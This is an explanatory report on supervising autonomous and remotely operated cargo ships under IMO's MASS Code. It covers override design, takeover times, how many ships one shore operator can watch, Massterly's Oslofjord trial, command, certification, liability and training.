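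Explanations reduce over-reliance only if they reveal the weakness in a recommendation. A fluent explanation may make a bad recommendation more convincing. Showing what the software has left out, as in the line about the boat on the right, gives the operator something specific to check. An experiment on over-reliance would need to include some wrong advice and count how often people followed it, with and without the explanation.

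### Override and transfer of control

Once the operator has decided to take control, the ship needs the simple, immediate and independent override set out in the MASS Code.

An override should be independent of the navigation software because that software may be the reason for the takeover. If the override is a button inside the navigation program, it will stop working when the program freezes. A separate switch that cuts the program's connection to the rudder would still work. A crew on board can have such a switch on the bridge, but an order from shore has to cross the communications link, so the override can act immediately only once the order reaches the ship.

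A badly designed override can cause a dangerous movement. Suppose the ship is turning right with 15 degrees of rudder to avoid a ferry, and the operator's lever ashore points straight ahead. If the lever takes effect immediately at takeover, the rudder returns to the middle and the ship gradually stops turning. Control engineers avoid this by starting from the rudder's current angle and changing it only when the operator moves the lever. This technique, called bumpless transfer, is one way to satisfy IMO's demand that a transfer cause no loss of control.

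IMO also requires that nobody can control the ship from more than one location at the same time. Otherwise, an officer on the bridge might order 10 degrees to the right while an operator ashore orders 10 to the left, each wondering why the ship does not respond. Both the centre and the ship have to show clearly which location has control. A planned transfer from one workstation to another could go like this:

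1. The new workstation receives the voyage plan, the traffic picture, the open alerts and the current rudder and engine settings.
2. The new operator checks them and accepts control.
3. The ship starts obeying the new workstation and stops obeying the old one in a single step.
4. The ship confirms the change to both, and the old workstation can then only watch.

The ship should keep the record of who has control. If the link fails between the third and fourth steps, both operators may be unsure, but the ship will still accept orders from only one place. Without a confirmation, neither operator should assume that the other is steering.

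The Code also calls for a safe transfer during an emergency or a failure at the centre, when the new operator may not have time to check everything. If the old workstation has lost power, it cannot release control, so the ship needs a rule that lets another authorised location take control without allowing anyone to do so by accident. When an emergency alarm sounds, IMO wants designated people, including the master, to be able to take control until the emergency is over. Transferring command from one master to another requires more than this technical transfer of control.

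### "Always able and prepared" to take over

IMO says crew and remote operators responsible for a ship should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions, "without risk to the outcome of the task". Its Code also calls for giving them "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, but does not specify a number of minutes.

Shipping already relies on people who are not constantly watching. Masters sleep while junior officers keep watch, and on many ships duty engineers rest in their cabins while the engine room is unattended. In their most recent emergency calls, masters in the survey had 10.3 minutes on average and needed 3.2. In the canal, everyone given a minute's notice took over before the collision, including people with no licence. A ship in open water can usually give far more notice, and it still has a fallback state if nobody responds.

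But people cannot achieve "always" in the literal sense. If a centre with 100 ships received an unplanned call every ten hours, as MUNIN assumed, and its operators responded properly to 99% of them, they would still mishandle about nine calls a year. Many of those calls would not be urgent, but some might be. The slow answers in the survey and the late takeovers in the canal suggest that 99% would be hard to reach when time is short. No takeover is "without risk" either, since even a skilled operator can choose the wrong manoeuvre.

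Gunhild Sætren, who manages the Arctic Safety Centre in Svalbard, argues in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* that meaningful control requires real authority, situational awareness, time and a genuine ability to intervene. She says it is "not just a symbolic emergency button". By that standard, a company cannot satisfy the Code just by telling its operators to stay alert.

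The provision is realistic as a limit on where and how a ship may sail. If operators need up to five minutes to take over and a narrow channel allows only one minute, the company should have someone in direct control before the ship enters, keep a crew on the bridge, or choose another route. It should plan for slow takeovers, because the average time doesn't show how long an operator who is tired or busy with something else might take.

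The ship also needs a deadline after which it stops waiting for the operator and begins its fallback. In the earlier example, the operator had to start the manoeuvre 4 minutes before closest approach. If the fallback is to stop, and stopping takes 5 minutes, the ship has to begin a minute earlier, which reduces the operator's time from 3 minutes 50 seconds to 2 minutes 50 seconds. The screen should show this deadline, because an operator who takes control just as the ship begins to stop could otherwise mistake the loss of speed for a fault. IMO wants remote operators to help test the systems in realistic scenarios before certification. Those tests would be a good opportunity to measure how long operators need to take control.

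## One centre supervising several ships

Moving a crew ashore saves little if every ship still needs its own operator. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat occupied around the clock takes about five people if each works 35 hours. Six ships would need about 29 people if each had its own seat, but only about five if they shared one.

Staffing is another motive besides cost. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, cites a 2021 forecast that shipping would be short of about 89,000 officers by 2026. SINTEF expects jobs ashore to attract people who want a normal family life, and its researcher Håvard Nordahl points out that someone who uses a wheelchair could do them.

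Owners also hope to save on the ship itself. In *Greener, smarter and safer shipping through autonomy*, Holm lists more room for cargo, lower building costs and lower energy use as benefits of leaving out crew facilities. Holm is chief operating officer of Massterly, which runs the Norwegian centre in Horten. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) cites a cost study in which savings on crew alone did not justify an autonomous ship, but a hull designed purely for cargo did. Owners get most of that benefit only if nobody is aboard, since even a crew of two needs shelter, heating and lifeboats.

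Holm's list also includes "no human error", which is too optimistic. Operators ashore still make mistakes, and one operator's mistake can now affect several ships.

When operators in a shared centre supervise several ships, a fault on one ship can leave another unwatched, even though nothing aboard the second ship has changed. This doesn't happen on conventional ships, where an officer who is busy with a fishing boat takes no attention away from any other ship. The company running a shared centre therefore has to decide how many ships each operator should supervise.

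### The fan-out formula and its flaw

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich devised a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out. Applied to ships, it is:

ships per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a ship can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it. If each ship can run alone for 25 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one operator can supervise 25/5 + 1 = 6 ships. The operator spends five minutes on each ship in turn and returns to the first after half an hour, just as its 25 minutes alone run out.

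MUNIN also planned for six ships per operator, but with more spare time. According to Arholm, the operator would actively monitor each ship for five minutes, then watch all six passively for 30 minutes. That leaves about half of every hour for unplanned calls.

Both times in the formula depend on where the ship is. In a narrow channel where a ship can run alone for only one minute, the result is 1/5 + 1 = 1.2, so the operator can handle one ship. Interaction time should also include the time the operator takes to recall what the ship was doing. If that adds a minute, the operator can handle five ships instead of the original six.

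A more serious flaw is that the formula assumes the ships take turns. Suppose instead that each of six ships needs attention for one sixth of the time, at random and independently of the others. At any given moment:

- The chance that no ship needs attention is (5/6)⁶ = 33.5%.
- The chance that exactly one does is 6 × 1/6 × (5/6)⁵ = 40.2%.
- The chance that two or more do is the remainder, 26.3%.

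The table repeats the calculation for smaller fleets. Its last column comes from a standard queueing model in which one operator handles calls in the order they arrive. Neglect times vary randomly around an average of 25 minutes, and interaction times around an average of 5 minutes.

| Ships | Time when two or more need attention | In an eight-hour watch | Average wait with one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
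| 2 | 2.8% | 13 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| 3 | 7.4% | 36 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 4 | 13.2% | 63 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 6 | 26.3% | 126 minutes | 7.1 minutes |

The percentages are optimistic for a lone operator because they are calculated as if every ship gets help as soon as it needs it. In the queueing model, ships that are still waiting add to the backlog, and two or more of the six ships need attention 58% of the time.

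Many of these calls could wait. A routine engine check can start seven minutes late without harm, but the operator in the earlier crossing example had less than four minutes to decide. The operator can take an urgent call first if they recognise it as urgent and can safely leave the ship they are already dealing with. To keep the time when two or more of six ships need attention at once below 1%, each ship could need attention for only about 1.6 minutes an hour.

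Ships also tend to need help for the same reasons, and therefore at the same time. If fog covers all six, each might need attention half the time, and two or more would then need it at once 89% of the time. Even with three ships, the figure would be 50%. A power cut in the centre, the loss of a shared satellite service or a faulty software update can affect every ship within seconds. Spreading the fleet over different waters reduces the risk from fog, but not from a fault in the centre.

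A second operator helps more if the two share the whole fleet. Suppose two operators have three ships each, and each ship again needs attention a sixth of the time. At least one operator then has two or more ships that need attention 14% of the time. If either operator can take any of the six ships, more than two ships need attention at once only 6% of the time. But each operator must then be ready to take over a ship that he or she has not been watching, and must first build up situational awareness. Sharing helps much less in the fog example, where more than two ships would need attention at once 66% of the time.

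### Tests with one, three and six ships

Arholm tested the effect of fleet size at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, for a master's thesis. The participants were 13 men aged 21 to 72, among them students, mariners and vessel traffic service staff. Four supervised one simulated ship, four supervised three, and five supervised six. Each man completed four half-hour runs, the first without incident. The other three, in random order, involved a breach of the collision regulations, a vessel that suddenly appeared on the chart, and a rudder failure.

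| Average | One ship | Three ships | Six ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated awareness (lower is better) | 1.82 | 2.55 | 2.61 |
| Self-rated workload (lower is lighter) | 1.80 | 2.58 | 2.66 |
| Reaction time | 37 seconds | 25 seconds | 52 seconds |

Awareness and workload differed significantly only between one ship and six (p = 0.048 and p = 0.038). Reaction times and passing distances did not differ significantly between the groups. Arholm concluded that the system failed to support awareness of more than one ship, which is a stronger conclusion than the tests support. The ratings for three ships are close to those for six, but with four or five people in a group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences. Self-rated awareness was also not significantly related to how far the ships stayed from danger, so the men who felt less aware did not necessarily perform worse.

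Every participant supervising more than one ship at some point concentrated on one of them for too long, and many of the neglected ships ran aground or collided. Twice, a participant with six ships slowed one down manually, turned to the others and came back to find it aground. Both groundings happened in the run without a planned incident.

Participants also took control of the wrong ship, which Arholm calls "ship confusion", and this caused at least one grounding. When they selected a ship on the status display, the radar and instrument displays switched to it but the control window did not. "One-click should change all of them, so you don't forget," one participant said. This fault is easy to fix, so the groundings are as much evidence of problems in a first version of the software as of any natural limit on the number of ships.

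The lack of audible alarms and having only 20 minutes of practice probably made the task harder. Other conditions probably made it easier. Most participants thought the traffic was too light, and they distrusted the automation, which may have made them watch it more closely. When participants were asked how many ships an operator could safely handle, their answers ranged from two to more than ten. The most common answer was four, but only three people gave it.

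Giving an operator fewer ships is not always better. Participants who supervised only one ship whistled, tapped their fingers and took phone calls. Arholm did not formally measure boredom, but four participants said they could not do the job for more than an hour.

Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues recorded where people look when they supervise three ships (*Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, 2023). Eight experienced navigators, four of whom worked for the Norwegian vessel traffic service, watched a simulated crossing of the Oslofjord in haze. The participants had a large map, a wider overview map and video from each ship. Six of the eye-tracking recordings were usable, and in five of these the participant looked at the maps for roughly 60% to 90% of the time.

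About nine minutes into the 12-minute scenario, a leisure boat came into conflict with one of the ships. For the first two and a half minutes, the boat appeared on the map but not on the ship's camera. After that, all four participants whose recordings were still usable turned more towards the video. Five of the six had focused tightly on the area around the two vessels. Focusing this way is sensible when dealing with one collision risk, but it leaves less attention for the other two ships. In the same scenario, a different ship failed to slow down and, less than a minute later, hit the dock at 10 knots.

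The scenario was a recording, so participants could only say what they would have done. The study had no group that supervised a single ship. Its main purpose was to try out the eye-tracking method. It provides some evidence that stress narrows attention, but no evidence that three ships is a safe number to supervise.

A figure for ocean voyages does not apply to short routes such as the Oslofjord crossing, which is 5.3 nautical miles long and takes about 32 minutes at 10 knots. If a ship needs close attention for five minutes at each end, that is nearly a third of the trip. With three such ships under way at random times, at least two would need close attention at once about 23% of the time, compared with 7% in the earlier calculation. A good timetable can keep the dockings apart, but they may still overlap if a ship is late.

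These two studies both point to the danger that an operator will deal with one ship and forget the others, but they do not support a general maximum number of ships per operator. Nor does the canal experiment by Veitch and colleagues, in which people did worse with three ferries than with one, or MUNIN's inconclusive test with six ships.

### Massterly's progress from one ship to three

Massterly, a joint venture between Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, has moved one job ashore, that of the chief engineer. The three ships involved are the Yara Birkeland and two electric barges, Marit and Therese, which the grocery company ASKO operates across the Oslofjord. The main steps were:

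- **June 2024:** DNV approved the idea in principle, with tests still to come.
- **November 2024:** The Chief-to-Shore project began.
- **July 2025:** Massterly received approval to operate one ship from shore.
- **October 2025:** The limit rose to two ships per operator.
- **February 2026:** Internal testing ended and a three-ship trial began.

The dates from November 2024 onwards come from WorkBoat365, which does not name the body that granted the approvals. *Shepherding the Fleet* (Advanced Maritime Technology Conference, 2026), which describes a session about the project, gives the same dates. Kongsberg Maritime (2024) said that DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority would oversee the tests, and expected full approval that year, but the first approval for a single ship came more than a year after the announcement.

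In shore-based operation, as Kongsberg Maritime describes it, an engineer in Horten monitors and controls systems such as power management, ballast water and deck machinery. The master and the navigator stay on board and keep in touch by radio and video. Kongsberg says the centre's job includes monitoring navigation, but the bridge teams still sail the ships.

Kongsberg says the crew of the Yara Birkeland fell from five to three and would fall to two when the technician moved ashore. During the February trial, two people were on the bridge of Therese, and SINTEF also gives a crew of two for Marit. If all three ships went from three people to two, seven people now do the work of nine, counting the engineer ashore. That is a meaningful reduction, but the three ships still need far more people than a single crew.

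The trial provides evidence about supervising machinery, which is easier to do from shore than navigation. An overheating bearing usually leaves more time to respond than a boat crossing ahead, and someone on board can inspect it. The centre can also send engineers to make repairs. A navigator ashore supervising three uncrewed ships would have less time to respond and no crew to ask. Kenneth Vestly, the technician on the first three-ship shift, told WorkBoat365 that talking to the crews made the job work. The project's coordinator had expected technology to be the hard part, but found that procedures and trust between ship and shore took more effort. The WorkBoat365 article gives no figures for alarms, response times or overlapping faults.

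According to SINTEF, all three ships were sharing a chief engineer by mid-2026. The partners next want approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. In late May 2026, they gave a demonstration in the Oslofjord of managing several ships as one fleet. During normal operation, the crew ashore sees only the most important information about each ship. If a ship has a problem, an alert sounds and the screens switch to a full view of that ship.

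Holm calls these the low-attention and high-attention views. In Massterly's plan, software would act as lookout and helmsman, each operator would act as officer of the watch, and one supervisor would oversee three operators.

An operator who switches to the high-attention view has less attention for the rest of the fleet. SINTEF says that another crew takes over when several ships have problems at once. This deals with overlapping alerts, but a ship can also need help without sending an alert, as the forgotten ships at MARIN did. It would be safer for a colleague to take over the rest of the fleet as soon as the first ship needs full attention, although the company would need more spare staff.

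### Survey vessels, offshore ships and Japanese centres

Some companies already operate uncrewed vessels. One of them, the 24-metre Reach Remote 1, maps and inspects the seabed, and SINTEF says using it cuts crew requirements by 75%. In the fleet system demonstrated in May, the full view for a ship in trouble matches the one operators already use for Reach Remote 1. Reach Remote 1's operators therefore have the detailed view designed for one ship, and the 75% saving does not depend on one person watching a fleet.

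The saving comes partly from replacing a large offshore ship with a much smaller vessel. A cargo ship cannot shrink in the same way because it still has to carry the cargo, so SINTEF considers shared supervision necessary for cargo ships to achieve comparable benefits.

Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, comes closer to supervising a fleet. Haagensen (2026), one of its presidents, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that several of the company's uncrewed vessels can carry out coastal surveillance in the Middle East at the same time under one centre ashore. Operators monitor the vessels and intervene when necessary. Haagensen does not say how many vessels each operator handles, so the centre could have one operator per vessel or far fewer.

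The company also runs large survey operations with small crews on board and specialists ashore, who control survey equipment remotely. This resembles Massterly's approach of moving one job ashore at a time. Kongsberg Maritime has announced a pilot project with offshore companies that takes the same approach to dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses the thrusters to hold a ship in place. The first phase involves two vessels and an operator ashore, but the operator will not necessarily supervise both vessels at once.

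In 2026, Japan's Nippon Foundation announced what it called the world's first simultaneous monitoring and support of several autonomous ships. Massterly had already begun its three-ship trial, so whether this was a first depends on what counts as an autonomous ship and as support. The Japanese fleet centres also have a different role from Massterly's. On Genbu, automation relieves the bridge watch and the shore centre adds a layer of monitoring and support, whereas on the Norwegian ships the centre replaces a member of the crew.

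| Operation | Work done ashore | People on board |
|---|---|---|
| Massterly's three ships | Chief engineer's work, by one technician for all three | Bridge team on each ship |
| Reach Remote 1 | Operation of the vessel and its survey work | None |
| Ocean Infinity's coastal surveillance | Monitoring and intervention for several vessels | None |
| Genbu | Monitoring and support | A reduced bridge watch |

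No operation in the table has both uncrewed cargo ships and a published number of ships per navigator. Survey and surveillance vessels are useful precedents for the technology and the work in the centre. But many survey tasks allow a vessel to stop and wait if the operator is busy, while a cargo ship in a shipping lane may have nowhere safe to stop.

### What the MASS Code says about several ships

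IMO sets no maximum number of ships per operator. This is reasonable, because six ships in mid-ocean may need less attention than two entering port. But it leaves the company and the flag state (the country where a ship is registered) to decide how many ships each operator can supervise.

The Code cites adding a second ship to a centre approved for one as an example of a change that can undermine the approval. It says that reviewing the assumptions behind the approval "may be necessary", which is surprisingly weak wording, since the operator's attention can now be divided between ships for the first time. A stronger provision says the company should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment when a change alters the concept of operations. Adding a sixth ship deserves the same scrutiny as adding a second, because in the earlier calculation, going from one ship to two adds 2.8 percentage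 points of overlap, while going from five to six adds 6.7.

A centre needs a separate certificate and a separate minimum safe manning document for each ship it operates. The manning document lists the staff that the ship requires. Six ships' documents could each correctly list one operator, even if the same person were operating all six ships at once.

IMO asks a centre with several ships to draw up a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Every flag state that has issued one of the ships' manning documents has to approve it. If the ships fly three flags, three authorities must approve the same plan, which could make it slow to change. The plan is the natural place to set out which ships one operator may supervise at the same time, when a colleague must step in and how many people remain in reserve. The manning levels have to cover emergencies and fallback states as well as normal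 operation.

The rules on alerts address the confusion seen at MARIN. A workstation that shows alerts from several ships should sort them by ship, and the operator should be able to pass the alerts from selected ships to another workstation. If one of six ships has an engine fire, the operator could keep that ship's alerts and send the rest to a colleague. Passing on the alerts does not by itself transfer control, so both operators need to know who may steer the other five ships.

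IMO also wants abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship to be classed as alarms, which are more urgent than warnings. A weak connection on one ship may be a minor fault, but weak connections on three ships at once suggest a failure in something they share. Software that sorts alerts only by ship could hide this pattern, so the centre also needs a view of the whole fleet.

The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, but the record attached to a centre's certificate has a section for operational restrictions. The form gives human factors and the number of control stations as examples, so a flag state could enter a maximum there. It could also set different limits for open water, port approaches and fog. The company's summary of how people and machines divide the work should make it possible to assess each operator's expected workload. For a shared centre, that assessment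 is useful only if it includes the busiest moments, because an average would hide the times when several ships need attention at the same time.

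## Command, staffing and certification

IMO wants every ship, even one with nobody aboard, to have a human master at all times, whatever the automation is doing. The master can be on board or ashore, but IMO wants them to have the means to intervene.

### One master at a time

The MASS Code attaches three main conditions to command:

- Only one master is responsible for a ship at any moment, but several may command it in turn during a voyage.
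- If crew or anyone else is on board, the master should be on board too.
- A master who takes command in a centre should first have enough time to build situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre.

MUNIN's unmanned bulk carrier would therefore have had at least three masters per voyage: one on board for departure, one ashore for the ocean passage and one on board for arrival.

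The partners behind Massterly's three ships want to move the navigator ashore and then the captain, but the Code's rule about people on board would let the captain leave only with the last of the crew. Read literally, the rule would even require a master on board whenever a repair technician visits or an uncrewed ship picks up survivors. IMO can't quite intend that, since another chapter provides for survivors to communicate with the centre.

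A master who lives on board can reach the bridge within minutes at any hour, but a master ashore goes home after work. Because the master should receive alerts at all times, the company has to either keep the master on call with a secure connection or transfer command at the end of every shift. With eight-hour shifts, the second option would involve 35 transfers between masters ashore during a 12-day ocean passage, while a conventional ship would normally have none.

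Working in shifts also takes more people, about five per seat, whereas two masters can share a conventional ship by taking turns at sea. On those figures, moving command ashore saves masters only if each commands at least three ships at once. The Code allows this, although it limits the number of masters per ship. But if two of the ships have emergencies at the same time, both will need decisions from the same master. The rules do not specify which duties the master may delegate. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the committee saw no need for separate provisions on delegation at this stage.

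IMO also wants companies to preserve the master's "overriding authority", a long-standing principle that lets a master put safety ahead of the company's wishes. Distance from the company's managers helps to protect that authority at sea, but a master in a shore control centre may work in the same building as the manager who wants the ship to sail on time.

### A voluntary code with a deadline

The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Governments can choose whether to use it. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on a mandatory version should start in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

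The Code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, where the flag state finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover passenger ships such as the Olympia Dream Seto. SOLAS deals mainly with international voyages, so ships that stay within one country, such as Genbu and the Yara Birkeland, depend on national rules unless their governments choose to apply the Code.

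Several delegations told the committee's working group that 2032 was unrealistic and suggested 2036. The group conceded that the date was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, and said it might have to revisit that target.

Before then, IMO plans an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The committee agreed in May to hold one, but its working group ran out of time to design it and left that to the next session, MSC 112. As of 5 December 2026, that session has not taken place. IMO's invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026), gives the dates.

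The draft instructions for MSC 112 cover a framework for the phase, a reporting template and a data repository. According to IMO, Japan has proposed a standard feedback form for the framework, South Korea has suggested three stages modelled on an earlier ballast water scheme, and the industry association One Sea wants strict deadlines. Some delegations worry about the burden on countries with few experts, and some insist that the 2030 date should not take precedence over good rules.

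Ships can already use the Code, but nobody has agreed on what they should report or in what form. Even if the committee settles this in December, only about a year of reports will be available when work on the mandatory version begins in 2028.

### The certificates

The flag state, or an organisation it recognises, certifies the ship and the centre separately. The last column of the table below shows how many documents six ships would need if each could be operated from either of two centres.

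| Document | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| MASS Safety Certificate | One ship and its autonomous and remote functions | 6 |
| MASS ROC Certificate | One centre's operation of one ship | 12 |
| Minimum safe manning document | The people required for one ship, or for one centre's operation of one ship | 18 |
| ROC Management Certificate | Safety management at one centre, if a separate company runs it | 2 |

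The record attached to the ship's certificate describes what the ship may do, who or what performs each function, the fallback states, any departures from ordinary rules and the approved centres. The centre's record covers its restrictions and the performance of the link. Surveyors inspect both ship and centre before certification, every year afterwards and at renewal. A major software update, or adding or removing an approved centre, can require an extra survey.

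During the drafting, the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) objected in *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) that the proposed centre certificate assumed a connection to a single ship, when one workstation might connect to several. The adopted form still has space for only one ship's details, so anyone who wants to know how busy a centre is must collect all its certificates.

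Suppose a centre operates ships under three flags, and one flag state withdraws its certificate because the backup power keeps failing. IMO wants that state to review the other certificates it has issued for the centre, but the Code has no provision for warning the other two flag states, whose ships depend on the same power supply.

Certificates record what inspectors found on the day, while daily operation depends on the safety management system, the procedures, responsibilities and checks that an IMO code already requires of shipping companies. A company that operates a MASS has to extend this system to any centre involved and document who does what. The system should cover software, cyber risks, emergencies that involve several locations, and the stress on the people involved.

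A shipowner may prefer to hire a specialist firm to run the centre. The firm can then use its own safety management system rather than each owner's, with a document of compliance for the firm and a management certificate for each centre. A centre with ten customers then does not have to follow ten sets of procedures. But the firm's system can conflict with the owner's. If the owner's procedures require an operator to call the master when another ship comes within two miles, and the centre's require it at one mile, the operator may follow the wrong one. The centre's system is meant to supplement the ship's and maintain its level of safety, so the owner and the firm need to find such conflicts before the ship sails.

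### One ship through the five approval steps

A hypothetical battery-powered container ship will cross 60 nautical miles of open water with nobody aboard and a master ashore. Its owner seeks approval from the flag state in five steps, some of which may overlap.

1. **Preliminary design development.** The owner submits the concept of operations, early design documents, a high-level risk assessment and a first draft of the requirements the ship will have to meet. The ship will steer itself at 10 knots for about six hours, and an operator will berth it under direct control. The risk assessment singles out the harbour entrance, where a lost link would leave little time to react.
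2. **Preliminary design approval.** A fuller risk assessment reveals that both antennas depend on one power supply, so the designers add another. The owner also sets out which tasks fall to people and which to software, in enough detail for the flag state to judge the operator's workload. A "regulatory gap analysis" lists the rules that the ship cannot follow as written and offers an alternative for each. The test plan includes faults, wrong inputs and fallback states.
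3. **Testing.** The owner tests each system and runs simulations, then receives provisional certificates that allow trial operation for a set period in a set area. A crew sails along as an extra safeguard. The ship drifts farther than expected while it waits for a lost link, so the owner moves the holding position away from a shoal and updates the documents. Simulation alone would not have been enough, because IMO does not accept it as a replacement for full-scale tests.
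4. **Final approval.** The owner links each test result to the requirement it supports and explains why the ship offers the safety expected of a conventional one. After an initial survey, the flag state issues the full certificates.
5. **Operation.** A year later, the owner wants the ship to sail in stronger winds. This changes the concept of operations, so the owner has to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

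Keeping a crew on board during trials makes them safer, but it also means that command from shore goes untested, because the master should be on board whenever anyone else is. The last trial voyages should therefore be uncrewed, perhaps with an escort boat nearby.

IMO has not quantified the safety expected of a conventional ship, and a new ship's accident record could not prove that it meets that standard. If conventional ships of this type had one serious accident per 1,000 ship-years, the new design would need about 3,000 ship-years without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Approval therefore has to rest on the risk assessment and the tests, and both can miss a hazard that nobody thought of.

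### The capability gap

A common worry about autonomous ships is a "responsibility gap", in which software makes a harmful decision that no person chose and nobody can fairly be held to account. Naming a master for every ship appears to solve this problem. Leite Neves da Luz argues in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the more precise danger is a "capability gap", in which the master has the responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means to carry it out.

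On this view, a master needs information good enough to judge whether the software is reliable in the present conditions, but not an account of every calculation. The master also needs enough time to act on that information, and authority must be clearly divided between the master, the operators and the company. Investigators need records that show whether the master could realistically have intervened.

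A ship's tracking system could lose a small fishing boat in heavy rain while the master ashore, who commands three ships, is busy with an engine fire on another. If an operator spots the boat on video 90 seconds before the collision and calls the master, it is already too late, because the ship needs two minutes to turn clear. The master would have been responsible throughout without ever having a chance to prevent the accident.

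Parts of this scenario have already occurred in simulators. The captain was called late in MUNIN's trial, and takeovers came late in the canal experiment. These experiments show that a person put in charge may not be able to act, although they did not test legal command.

The capability gap also matters for the flag state. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships and to ensure that a qualified master is in charge of each. Leite Neves da Luz interprets this as requiring effective control, but not command from the bridge. A master ashore could therefore meet the requirement, though not if they were master in name only. The same applies to the master's duty to help people in distress.

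The capability gap is a better guide for designers than the responsibility gap, because they can measure and improve information, time and controls. But responsibility can be unclear even when the master is as capable as anyone could ask. Suppose the master had ten minutes, checked every display and saw a plausible picture, because the software had made an error that no reasonable master would have caught. Who should answer for the resulting collision is still unclear. A capability gap can also create a responsibility gap, since it is unfair to blame someone for failing to do the impossible. A court or an employer may blame the master anyway, because the master is the easiest person to identify.

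Leite Neves da Luz wants the experience-building phase to examine situations in which command might fail, including transfers between centres, weak links, competing alerts from several ships and attempts to override the software under time pressure. Counting voyages without casualties would miss most of these, because uneventful crossings provide little evidence of a master's ability to intervene. A single failed attempt may show exactly what was missing. Companies will have to be willing to report such failures, which is a good reason for IMO to decide early who may see the reports.

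### Liability and centres abroad

The Code does not cover who pays for damage or who can be prosecuted. IMO does want software to be traceable to whoever developed, deployed or operated it. This would help investigators establish what went wrong with the fishing boat, but a court would still have to use other laws to divide the blame among the shipowner, the centre and the software supplier.

IMO reports that at the May session one state raised the possibility of strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove fault. This would help the owner of the fishing boat, who could not reasonably be expected to find the error in the tracker. The objection is that it could make an autonomous ship more expensive to insure than a conventional ship with the same accident rate. The adopted preamble does not mention liability, and IMO's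 Legal Committee is working through its own list of questions about MASS.

A centre in another country raises further problems. A ship might fly the flag of country A, be controlled from a centre in country B and have a collision in the waters of country C. Country A issues the certificates, and the form for the centre includes its address, but the Code does not explain what follows if that address is abroad. Inspectors from A may need permission to enter the building. If police in B seize the centre's computers as evidence, they may cut off other ships that are still at sea. Country C may want to question an operator who has never been there.

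The law of the sea gives the flag state jurisdiction over a ship's master, officers and crew, but it is unclear whether an operator in a foreign office counts as crew. Under the Code, a control station's location should not affect its ability to control the ship, but this does not settle which country's courts or inspectors have authority over the station. Flag states could remove some of the uncertainty by certifying a foreign centre only if its host country guarantees access for inspectors and investigators.

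Companies have a practical reason to want centres abroad, because three centres eight time zones apart could let all staff work by day. But each transfer of command would also place the master under a different legal system.

### Training remote operators

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned a study of what remote operators need to know, and *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023) lists the results. EMSA's *Competences for MASS ROC Operators* explains that the researchers first modelled the tasks in a future centre, from voyage planning and cargo operations to engineering and emergencies. For each task, they specified the information and resources the operator would need and the other people involved, and then derived the competences. This method can identify skills that no ship's officer has needed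 before, but it relies on predictions about centres that mostly did not yet exist.

In June 2025, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) introduced a remote operator training scheme for organisations to try out. Its *Remote operator training and certification pilot framework* presents the scheme as an initial benchmark, to be reviewed and amended. Under the *RO Training Descriptor*, trainees progress in phases through approved courses, simulator sessions and experience in service. Managers need different knowledge from operators, and the management tables in the *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* include the rules on data networks, cyber security, workplace safety and ships' certificates.

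Under IMO's Code, remote operators should be qualified to at least the level of the STCW Convention, the international treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping. They should also be trained in remote operations, get to know the particular ship and take part in its drills. The training in remote operations has no syllabus yet. IMO plans to write guidance during the experience-building phase and mandatory standards later, so for now each flag state decides how much training is enough.

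| | Starting point | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European study | Tasks in a future centre | Research |
| British framework | Phased courses and experience | Voluntary pilot |
| MASS Code | Existing seafarers' qualifications plus extra training | Voluntary international minimum |

A conventional officer's certificate gives no assurance that its holder can recognise a frozen camera image, so under the Code that skill depends on the additional training. Anyone who lists an operator's tasks will soon identify the skill, and a phased course can teach it on a simulator.

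STCW is also awkward to apply ashore because it requires the officer on watch to be on the bridge or in a directly associated place, such as the chartroom. The Code lets a flag state treat a centre as such a place, even if it is hundreds of miles away. According to IMO, one delegation objected that nobody has enough experience of these centres to justify this. The objection is reasonable, since an officer ashore, unlike one in the chartroom, can't walk to the bridge if the screens fail.

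### Whether operators need experience at sea

An STCW certificate for a watchkeeping officer normally requires at least a year of service at sea, so an operator who qualifies in the usual way will have experience at sea. But the Code refers to a level of qualification and leaves flag states to consider how STCW standards apply to jobs in a control centre. A flag state might therefore accept equivalent training ashore instead.

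One argument for sea experience is that it develops ship sense, a feel for how a ship moves. Someone who has felt a loaded ship respond slowly to the rudder may find it easier to interpret a motion reading or a predicted track. Experience also helps in dealing with people, such as a fishing skipper who gives a vague answer over the radio. Crews may also trust a colleague who has done their job.

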